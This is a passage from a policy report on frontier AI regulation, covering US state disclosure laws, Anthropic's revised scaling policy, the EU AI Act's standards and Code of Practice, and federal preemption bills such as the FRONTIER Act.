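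Christiano's prediction has therefore been fairly accurate, although people who think only a power to block releases would be effective will disagree. Campos correctly predicted that policymakers would adopt frameworks without requiring a limit on risk, but he was too pessimistic about how soon they would ask for more. In 2023, he challenged defenders to show any industry that had raised its ambitions within five years, and Illinois added compulsory audits less than three years later. However, a company with a lenient framework can pass those audits, so they do not address his main complaint.

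### Whether disclosure laws freeze current practice

Critics object that these laws only codify what the companies were already doing. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to decide what to do. Illinois likewise does not decide which models are acceptable.

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks could discourage them from making ambitious promises. Suppose Tern's framework says it will not release a model that gives a novice real help with making a dangerous virus. If Tern releases one, California can fine it. Tern can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. But a careful lawyer might still advise Tern against making such a specific promise, because the state would find it harder to prove that Tern had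 broken a vague one.

But a company's framework cannot easily go out of date if the company must review it every year, and a company that weakens its framework must publicly explain why. Disclosure requirements also reveal differences between companies that legislators could use later. CSIS lists Michigan and Massachusetts among the other states with bills of this kind. Each new state can copy the common text or, like Illinois, add to it.

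American securities law suggests that disclosure rules can become stricter, but often slowly and after a scandal. Congress introduced the modern system in 1933 but did not create a dedicated regulator for company auditors until 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Illinois moved much faster and without a disaster, though it is one state and its first audits have not yet taken place.

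### When modest climate policies led to stricter ones

Climate policy has a longer record of small first steps, and some of them clearly led to stronger policy. The European Union launched its carbon market in 2005. Factories and power plants needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, but governments issued too many permits and gave almost all of them away. By 2007 a permit cost almost nothing.

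The system survived, and over about 18 years legislators tightened it from a weak measure into one of the world's strictest climate policies. From 2013, the EU set a single limit on emissions and reduced it by 1.74 per cent a year. It raised that rate to 2.2 per cent from 2021 and 4.3 per cent from 2024. The price of a permit briefly passed €100 in early 2023.

Researchers call this policy sequencing, which means using early policies to remove obstacles to stricter ones. In 2018, Michael Pahle and colleagues drew on the experience of Germany and California to argue that governments can tighten policy over time if their first policies reduce costs, win over or compensate opponents, build competent institutions, and address the fear that other countries will do nothing. For example, subsidies for wind and solar power made clean energy cheaper and created companies that profited from further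 climate policy.

In 2017, Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner described a similar sequence in California and the EU, where support for clean technology came before carbon prices. They also warned that early policies can be wasteful and become entrenched, since firms that receive a subsidy will campaign to keep it. An early policy therefore creates supporters, but they may defend that policy rather than back the next one.

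These findings come largely from places that later adopted stricter policies. A researcher who studies only those places will find a modest policy before nearly every strict one and may conclude that the first caused the second. The voluntary programmes in the Clinton administration's 1993 climate plan were also a modest first step, yet the United States still has no national carbon tax more than 30 years later. The programmes produced experience and information but did not create a large industry that would profit from a tax.

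By this test, disclosure laws for frontier AI are a less promising first step than clean energy subsidies. The laws give officials experience and information, and they get companies used to dealing with a regulator. But they do not make safety much cheaper, and companies that comply gain from a licensing system only if it holds back their rivals. Illinois's audits are more promising because they should create a profession of AI auditors with a commercial reason to want more audits, though these auditors might not have the same reason to support a licence or a pause.

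The EU carbon market was also easy to tighten because legislators could lower its emissions cap without designing a new system. The three AI laws set numerical thresholds for which companies they cover and deadlines for reporting, but no numerical limit on how much risk a model may pose. To limit risk, a legislature would have to add a new duty, which would face much the same opposition as SB 1047 did.

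Even if early laws do lead to stricter ones, the process might be too slow. If frontier AI laws took 18 years to tighten, as the EU carbon market did, California would reach its strict stage in about 2043. Hubinger's reply to Campos relied on opportunities coming much faster than that. Legislators have used several opportunities since 2023 to pass three laws, but all three left out the step his plan most depended on.

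### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic replaced its RSP with a third version. The old policy publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. Williams and Freund read this as implying a pause if Anthropic could not provide those protections in time. The new version dropped the commitment, though Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

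Anthropic's main argument was that safety depends on every frontier developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one company paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

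Anthropic gave three specific reasons. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections needed for later models. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that defending model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

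Williams and Freund mention a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would force the company to pause. This is a serious problem for any framework in which the company judges its own model, and a good argument for having somebody else judge it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched them. Neither promise applies when Anthropic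 has no clear lead and at least one close competitor cannot make that argument, which is also when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

Critics read the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes it as abandoning many earlier commitments, including a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the RSP as an explicit commitment and told people to hold the company to it.

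Anthropic's defenders point out that the promise always had an exception. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any competitor on course to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to think it was better for the company to be honest about this than to make a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

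Campos had objected to this kind of exception in 2023. He called it the "white knight clause" because every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals and can use that belief to justify going ahead. As a remedy, he wanted each RSP to state that it was not a basis for regulation and to refer readers to the measures that would be sufficient. The new policy partly adopts this by listing such measures separately, and Anthropic says that outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply them.

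Hubinger's plan relied on company promises lasting until governments made them compulsory for everyone, and that prediction failed for the pause. Governments made publication compulsory but not the pause, and Anthropic then withdrew its commitment to pause, partly because governments had not acted. Christiano had also thought that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely, but the company removed that commitment before anyone could see whether it worked.

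The framework did change the company's behaviour in other ways. Anthropic credits it with leading to the weapons filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. But the filters were achievable at a reasonable cost. The evidence suggests that a company will follow a framework it can rewrite when the measures are of this kind, but may not follow it when doing so would mean falling behind.

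Companies also routinely rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic lists eight versions of its own between September 2023 and May 2026. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. A revision in April 2026 instead added oversight by allowing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, without needing any government's agreement.

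California's law did not prevent the February change, and probably could not have. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the RSP as voluntary. An ordinary reason for having separate documents is that the law defines catastrophic risk in its own way. But separate documents also let a company keep its ambitious promises out of the one the state enforces, as critics of disclosure laws would expect.

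Williams and Freund instead conclude from Anthropic's reasoning that if no company can reasonably pause alone, a company that believes a pause may be necessary should campaign for rules that bind everyone. They thought Anthropic was doing less of this than its own reasoning called for. Anthropic's new safety goals include publishing a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed policies that become stricter as the risk grows.

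## Technical standards as proof of compliance in the European Union

American state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework but leave most of its content to the company. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements that apply to everyone and relies on documents written outside the legislature, such as technical standards, to explain what those requirements mean in practice. Because many companies will do only what a standard describes, the standard can supply most of a requirement's content. It cannot repeal the requirement, which binds companies even when no standard exists for it.

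### From a broad requirement to a technical standard

Since 1985, the EU has limited product safety laws to "essential requirements" and left the details to standards bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission first asks a recognised body to write standards for a particular law. Expert committees draft them, anyone interested can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote. The Commission then checks each standard against the law and, if it approves, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect.

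A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. The company may use another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The Act requires, for example, that the risks remaining in such a system be "acceptable", but it does not define how much risk is acceptable.

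Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified men and 9 per cent of qualified women. The Act does not settle whether this three-point gap is acceptable. Without a standard, the company must choose a limit and defend it if a regulator asks. A standard could set the limit, or only list steps for measuring and reducing the gap. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee writing the AI standards, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on processes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce (*Bias baked in*, 2025). If the standard only listed steps, the company could complete them all, keep the gap and still be presumed to comply.

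*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) says the EU had never before used harmonised standards to certify respect for fundamental rights. Deciding how much discrimination to tolerate is a political judgement, unlike measuring how fast a toy burns. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so a private committee's decision about discrimination can acquire legal force. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object, but only after the Commission has cited the standard.

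### A separate code for the most capable models

Frontier models come under a different chapter of the Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The imaginary company Tern used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model, thirty times the European threshold.

No harmonised standard existed for such models, so the Act provided for a Code of Practice that companies could use in the meantime. Tern can sign the Code and cite it as evidence that it complies with the Act, but signing does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does. If Tern refuses to sign, it must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

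In November 2023, while negotiators were finishing the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the underlying models, as a softer alternative to law. The European Parliament resisted, and the final Act kept binding duties and made the Code a means of meeting them.

### How the drafters changed one duty

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market because of the model's reach or its consequences for matters such as public safety or fundamental rights. A developer still has to know which risks to look for, how to test for them and when to stop.

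Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the companies building the models also met the chairs in workshops that other participants did not attend.

| Text | Risks the developer must assess |
|---|---|
| AI Act (2024) | All systemic risks, with no fixed list |
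| First and second drafts (November and December 2024) | A core list that included harm to fundamental rights |
| Third draft (March 2025) | A shorter core list, with fundamental rights moved to a second category |
| Final Code (July 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus any others the developer identifies |

Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* describes the second category as "only if you find it". The drafters moved fundamental rights there on the reasoning that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible. Campaigners disagreed. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, argues that the drafters read the Act too narrowly, and criticizes them for making privacy risks optional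 and omitting environmental ones.

The Act supports both sides to some extent. Its definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, which favours the campaigners. But it also covers only dangers specific to the most capable models, which favours the other side because small, simple models can discriminate too. The change matters less to people mainly worried about catastrophe, since the risks that worry them most stayed on the compulsory list.

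The third draft also gave companies more freedom to choose their methods. According to LexisNexis (2025), the drafters removed key performance indicators and shifted the text from prescriptive rules towards results. This change lets a company adopt a better test as soon as one appears, but gives officials fewer fixed measures for judging whether the company has done enough.

In the spring of 2025, lobbyists asked the drafters to cut the Code further by making outside testing voluntary and removing detailed requirements for companies' own evaluation teams. The final Code still commits signatories to bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

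The final Code also contains a duty to stop, which the American state laws lack. Each signatory defines in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, explains its reasoning to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), and promises not to release a model that exceeds the limit. Tern would still choose its own threshold for how much help its model could give with making a virus. But if its testers disagreed about whether the model had crossed that threshold, Tern would have to justify its conclusion to officials who can demand more information.

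The Code requires less public disclosure than California's law. Signatories send their full framework and model reports to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency provisions and weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They also objected that nobody had consulted Parliament about the changes.

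The Code's final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). By early August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

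Meta refused to sign the Code and so gave up a convenient way of proving that it complies with the Act, but the Act still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks. The pledges that companies made to the White House had no such law behind them, so a company that stayed out had no duty to do anything they described.

### Who writes the standards for high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC gave the work on high-risk systems to a joint committee, JTC 21, which does not publish its membership. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16 per cent and civil society groups for 9 per cent.

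In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, they gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

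The two counts may not conflict. Companies directly employed only 38 per cent of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found, so its majority depends on including consultants, some of whom the survey may have classed as independents. Its count was also incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. If the total were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on where the 57 people it missed worked. Outsiders cannot check whether the counts conflict because the survey results are on a platform closed to the public.

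Head counts may be a poor measure of influence over the standards. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. A multinational can also join the national standards body in each country where it has an office. One expert described hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager.

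National delegations vote on JTC 21's strategic decisions. Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They cannot vote but have some influence over drafting. One of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

In its defence, the Commission says that standards need people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the finished text. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone working for an AI provider. CEN and CENELEC replied that their drafts go through a public enquiry open to all interested parties, and that they had publicised the AI work more than usual, including through a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules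 still keep working documents inside the organisations.

A dispute over an existing international standard is a better test of industry influence than the membership figures. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees said that big technology companies pushed hard for the EU to accept it as proof of quality management under the Act. But the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said that companies could have used the standard's definition to weigh human rights against profit.

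The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. Industry had a text ready and many people on the committee, but it could not get the text accepted as proof of compliance because the Act had already defined what the standard needed to protect. The dispute still delayed work on quality management for more than a year.

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman about secrecy. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration on 25 November 2026. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness. Her finding concerns the Commission's supervision, so it does not settle whether the standards will be demanding enough.

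### How late standards postponed the law

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. When officials reviewed all the drafts that February, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together. By December, the committee had a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In February 2026, six months before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply, the Commission confirmed that it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act.

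The EU responded by changing the law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the Commission's confirmation that standards or other guidance were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and national governments chose fixed dates instead. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems.

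| Duties | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models, including frontier models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

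The delay therefore affected high-risk uses, not the duties on frontier models. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) confirms that the start date for the enforcement powers did not change. The omnibus also widened the AI Office's role by giving it sole responsibility for many AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both the model and the system.

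The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The missing standard led legislators to postpone a law they had already passed, whereas in the earlier voting model a standard crowds out a law because legislators are fairly content with what the standard already provides.

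This gives companies that dislike a rule a reason to delay the standard. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected big technology companies of doing so to keep the work at the international level. But they offered no proof, and a dispute about whether a text fits the law would take time even if everyone wanted to finish quickly. Small companies have an interest in prompt standards because they can least afford lawyers to interpret the Act.

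Late standards were probably not the only cause, since national authorities were also behind schedule and European politicians were under pressure to make the economy more competitive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and criticises the omnibus for changes that were "more cosmetic than real". The omnibus probably removed little of the law's substance, since it disappointed a critic who wanted lighter rules. Legislators also used it to ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

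### What the Act would require without standards

Whether standards displaced anything depends on what the EU would have done without them. If legislators had passed the same broad requirements without planning any standards, the duties on hiring software might well have applied from August 2026. Companies would have worked out for themselves what "acceptable" risk meant, and regulators and courts would have corrected them case by case. Enforcement would have started earlier but been less predictable, and some companies would have done very little until the first rulings. Compared with this scenario, the decision to rely on standards may have delayed those duties by up to 16 months.

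Legislators could also have put the technical detail into the AI Act. This would have kept political choices with elected politicians, but the Act took more than three years to pass without that detail, and Parliament would have needed to amend it whenever testing methods changed. The delay could easily have been longer than the one the standards caused.

The Act already offered a third possibility. When standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of conformity. Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, want the Commission to use them for any digital standard that causes serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was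 not planning any common specifications, though it might issue guidance. They would also have taken time to write, but if the Commission had started when the first deadline slipped, legislators would have had a weaker reason to postpone the duties.

For high-risk systems, the evidence so far suggests that the AI Act's requirements have been delayed rather than displaced. They are still law, and the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, so Parliament and the national governments would have to pass another law to postpone them again. The delay would become displacement if lawmakers kept postponing the requirements, or if the Commission approved standards that were weaker than the Act. The omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and older product laws, and these could be late as well.

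For frontier models, the Code has mostly just implemented the Act. It narrowed the compulsory list of risks and gave companies considerable freedom over methods, but the legal duties began on time and bind companies that refuse to sign. The Code cannot have displaced a licensing system from the Act, because legislators settled the Act's contents before anyone drafted the Code.

A harmonised standard for frontier models could change this balance. The Act allows such a standard to replace the Code, and a company that followed it would gain the presumption of conformity that signatories now lack. The AI Office can currently tell a signatory that its risk assessment is inadequate without having to rebut that presumption. Under a harmonised standard, inadequacy would be harder to show, and the content of the assessment would depend on a committee like JTC 21.

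## Standards that bar stricter rules by law

A lenient European standard could weaken the AI Act in practice, but legislators could still pass stricter rules later. In the United States, a federal standard could bar states from passing stricter rules, because federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. States may exceed the federal standard if Congress writes it as a floor, but not if Congress writes it as a ceiling.

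Suppose Congress passes an AI law with a stringency of 6 out of 10, while California lawmakers want an 8 and Texas lawmakers want a 2. If the federal law is only a floor, developers must meet 8 in California and 6 in Texas. Since they usually sell the same model everywhere, 8 may become the national standard in practice. If the federal law is also a ceiling, developers only have to meet 6 in both states.

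When a statute sets a ceiling, it bars stricter state rules directly, whatever its sponsors intended and whether or not it reassured anyone. How much regulation is lost still depends on what the states would otherwise have done. For example, a ceiling at strictness level 6 displaces nothing in a year when no state would have gone beyond level 4.

The loss may therefore come years after the law takes effect. Suppose the strictest state law is a 4 until 2030, when some state would have passed an 8. A federal law of 6 that starts in 2027 would be two points stricter than any state law for three years, then two points weaker than the 8 it blocks, so the losses would cancel the gain by the end of 2032. If the ceiling expires at the end of 2029, the public keeps the gain and the state can pass its 8 on time. A permanent ceiling would also cause no loss if federal officials raised their standard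 to 8 by 2030. The two things to look for in a preemption bill are when the ceiling ends and who can raise it.

### Preemption with nothing in return

In the first attempt at preemption, in May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without setting a federal standard. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that this moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it and proposed a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

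Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July. Some Republicans wanted to protect laws in their own states. Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then turned against it. We can't tell from the vote how many senators objected to preemption itself and how many objected only to getting nothing in return.

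Republicans tried again that autumn to pass preemption by attaching it to the annual defence bill. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports a significant backlash from Republican governors, and Congress passed the bill without the provision. The same article describes a leaked draft order in which President Trump dismissed California's SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. The administration saw little need for a disclosure standard, yet the draft asked officials to consider a federal one as a means of overriding conflicting state laws.

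Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. A president cannot void a state law by order, so he relied on a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes the task force's first success. In April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Colorado legislators then replaced the act with a milder law, with no federal standard to fill the gap. They had already postponed the act once, so the lawsuit was probably not the only cause.

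### A standard as the price of preemption

By June 2026, supporters of preemption were offering a federal standard in return for it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan accepted three years of it in exchange for licensed auditors and federal regulations for frontier developers.

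This looks like an unusual form of crowding in. The state laws gave Democrats something to trade, and the desire to override those laws produced a federal proposal stricter than any of them. But the bargain does not fully explain the proposal. Trahan wrote that she was motivated by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which would have been a reason for federal rules even if no state had passed a law.

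Many people thought the draft bill still offered too little. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The House Democrats' AI commission complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

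Obernolte and Trahan proposed stronger federal oversight in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let the government suspend a dangerous model. It would override fewer state laws than the June draft, but permanently. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation. Neither committee appears to have voted on it by early December. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

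Anthropic wrote a third text and circulated it privately to lawmakers until Politico published it on 16 October. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

### How the three texts compare

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's AI centre | Independent auditors for large developers, plus licensed ones for the very largest | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
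| Who sets standards | Commerce and its AI centre, by regulation | A new under secretary at Commerce, by regulation | Congress alone |
| Who can block a model | Nobody has an express power to do so | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| State law overridden | Laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Laws on the same three subjects, plus state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
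| How the rules can change | By regulation for three years, after which they lapse unless Congress renews them | By yearly official review, within limits | Only by a new act of Congress |

Both House texts would have auditors judge whether a company's safety framework is good enough, which Illinois does not require. But the FRONTIER Act would require this only for developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Suppose Tern, the imaginary company with $2 billion in annual revenue, has spent $4 billion on AI over three years. The June draft would require it to hire a licensed auditor, while the FRONTIER Act would require only that an independent auditor check each year whether it followed its own framework.

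The licensed auditors would also apply a lenient test. Under the FRONTIER Act, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. It would pass at any chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent. The test is still stricter than the state laws, which set no limit on risk.

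A company might also ignore an unfavourable assessment. Bullock points out that the June draft is unclear about what happens if an auditor finds a developer's protections inadequate. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to reply within 14 days, and the auditor must then say whether the reply is adequate. The Act sets no explicit fine for rejecting the auditor's advice, but it directs officials to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory.

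Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so a model could stay off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

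This power could block a release, but developers would not need permission to launch, which a licensing system would require. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, which is how two Anthropic models were restricted in June 2026. Bullock criticises that action for giving the company no due process.

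The FRONTIER Act also restricts how officials can update it. They must review the minimum requirements for company frameworks every year and can tighten them, but they can raise and not lower the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, officials could not bring that model under the law unless Congress changed it.

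### What happens when Congress does nothing

Under the June draft, both the federal duties and the ban on state laws would end after three years unless Congress acted. Companies that wanted a single national rule would then need a new bill, and supporters of stricter rules could demand something in return. The draft would also require the AI centre to report each year on gaps in its legal powers, which would give Congress a list of possible additions.

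Under the FRONTIER Act, both the federal duties and the limits on states would continue by default. In the earlier voting model, the federal standard would be the fallback unless Congress passed another bill, and no state could improve on it. A company satisfied with the standard would only have to block such a bill.

Both House texts could also create a temporary gap. The June draft's limits on state law would take effect the day it became law, and the FRONTIER Act sets no later start date for its own limits. But both would give developers up to a year to publish the framework required by federal law. For much of that year, California might be unable to enforce its framework requirement while no federal one applied. Companies would probably keep publishing their frameworks, but doing so would temporarily be voluntary again. A clause keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent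 began would close the gap.

### Which state laws would go

Both House texts target the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but they differ in how far they would reach beyond those laws. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft takes the current floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three laws, but Roll Call notes that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

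The June draft covers any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock expects courts to judge a law by what it does rather than what it claims to regulate. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect gave orders to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. A state law on children's chatbots might be struck down for the same reason if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock also thinks the draft would override a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

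The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on three listed subjects, but preserves their laws protecting children. The quoted phrase could be read as sparing existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names the three state safety laws as the Act's targets.

The bill would probably bar state licensing too, because its section on outside audits mentions any requirement that a developer obtain "approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. States could still apply general liability law, and perhaps write a liability rule for AI. They might also be able to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as a bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 does, because a simple ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports.

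### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had asked for much more in June. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the company told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic proposed mandatory tests, an independent evaluator and fines based on a company's global revenue, according to Quartz (2026), and Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation".

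Critics thought the October draft fell well short of this. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could "slam" the policy window shut and forestall stronger rules. He bases this on the evaluators, the procedure for blocking a model, and how the rules could change.

Evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft bars companies from tying an evaluator's pay to the audit's result. That would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but a company could still switch evaluators the following year after an unfavourable one.

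Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model. The judge would give no special weight to the views of officials or evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are now, because it stops state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

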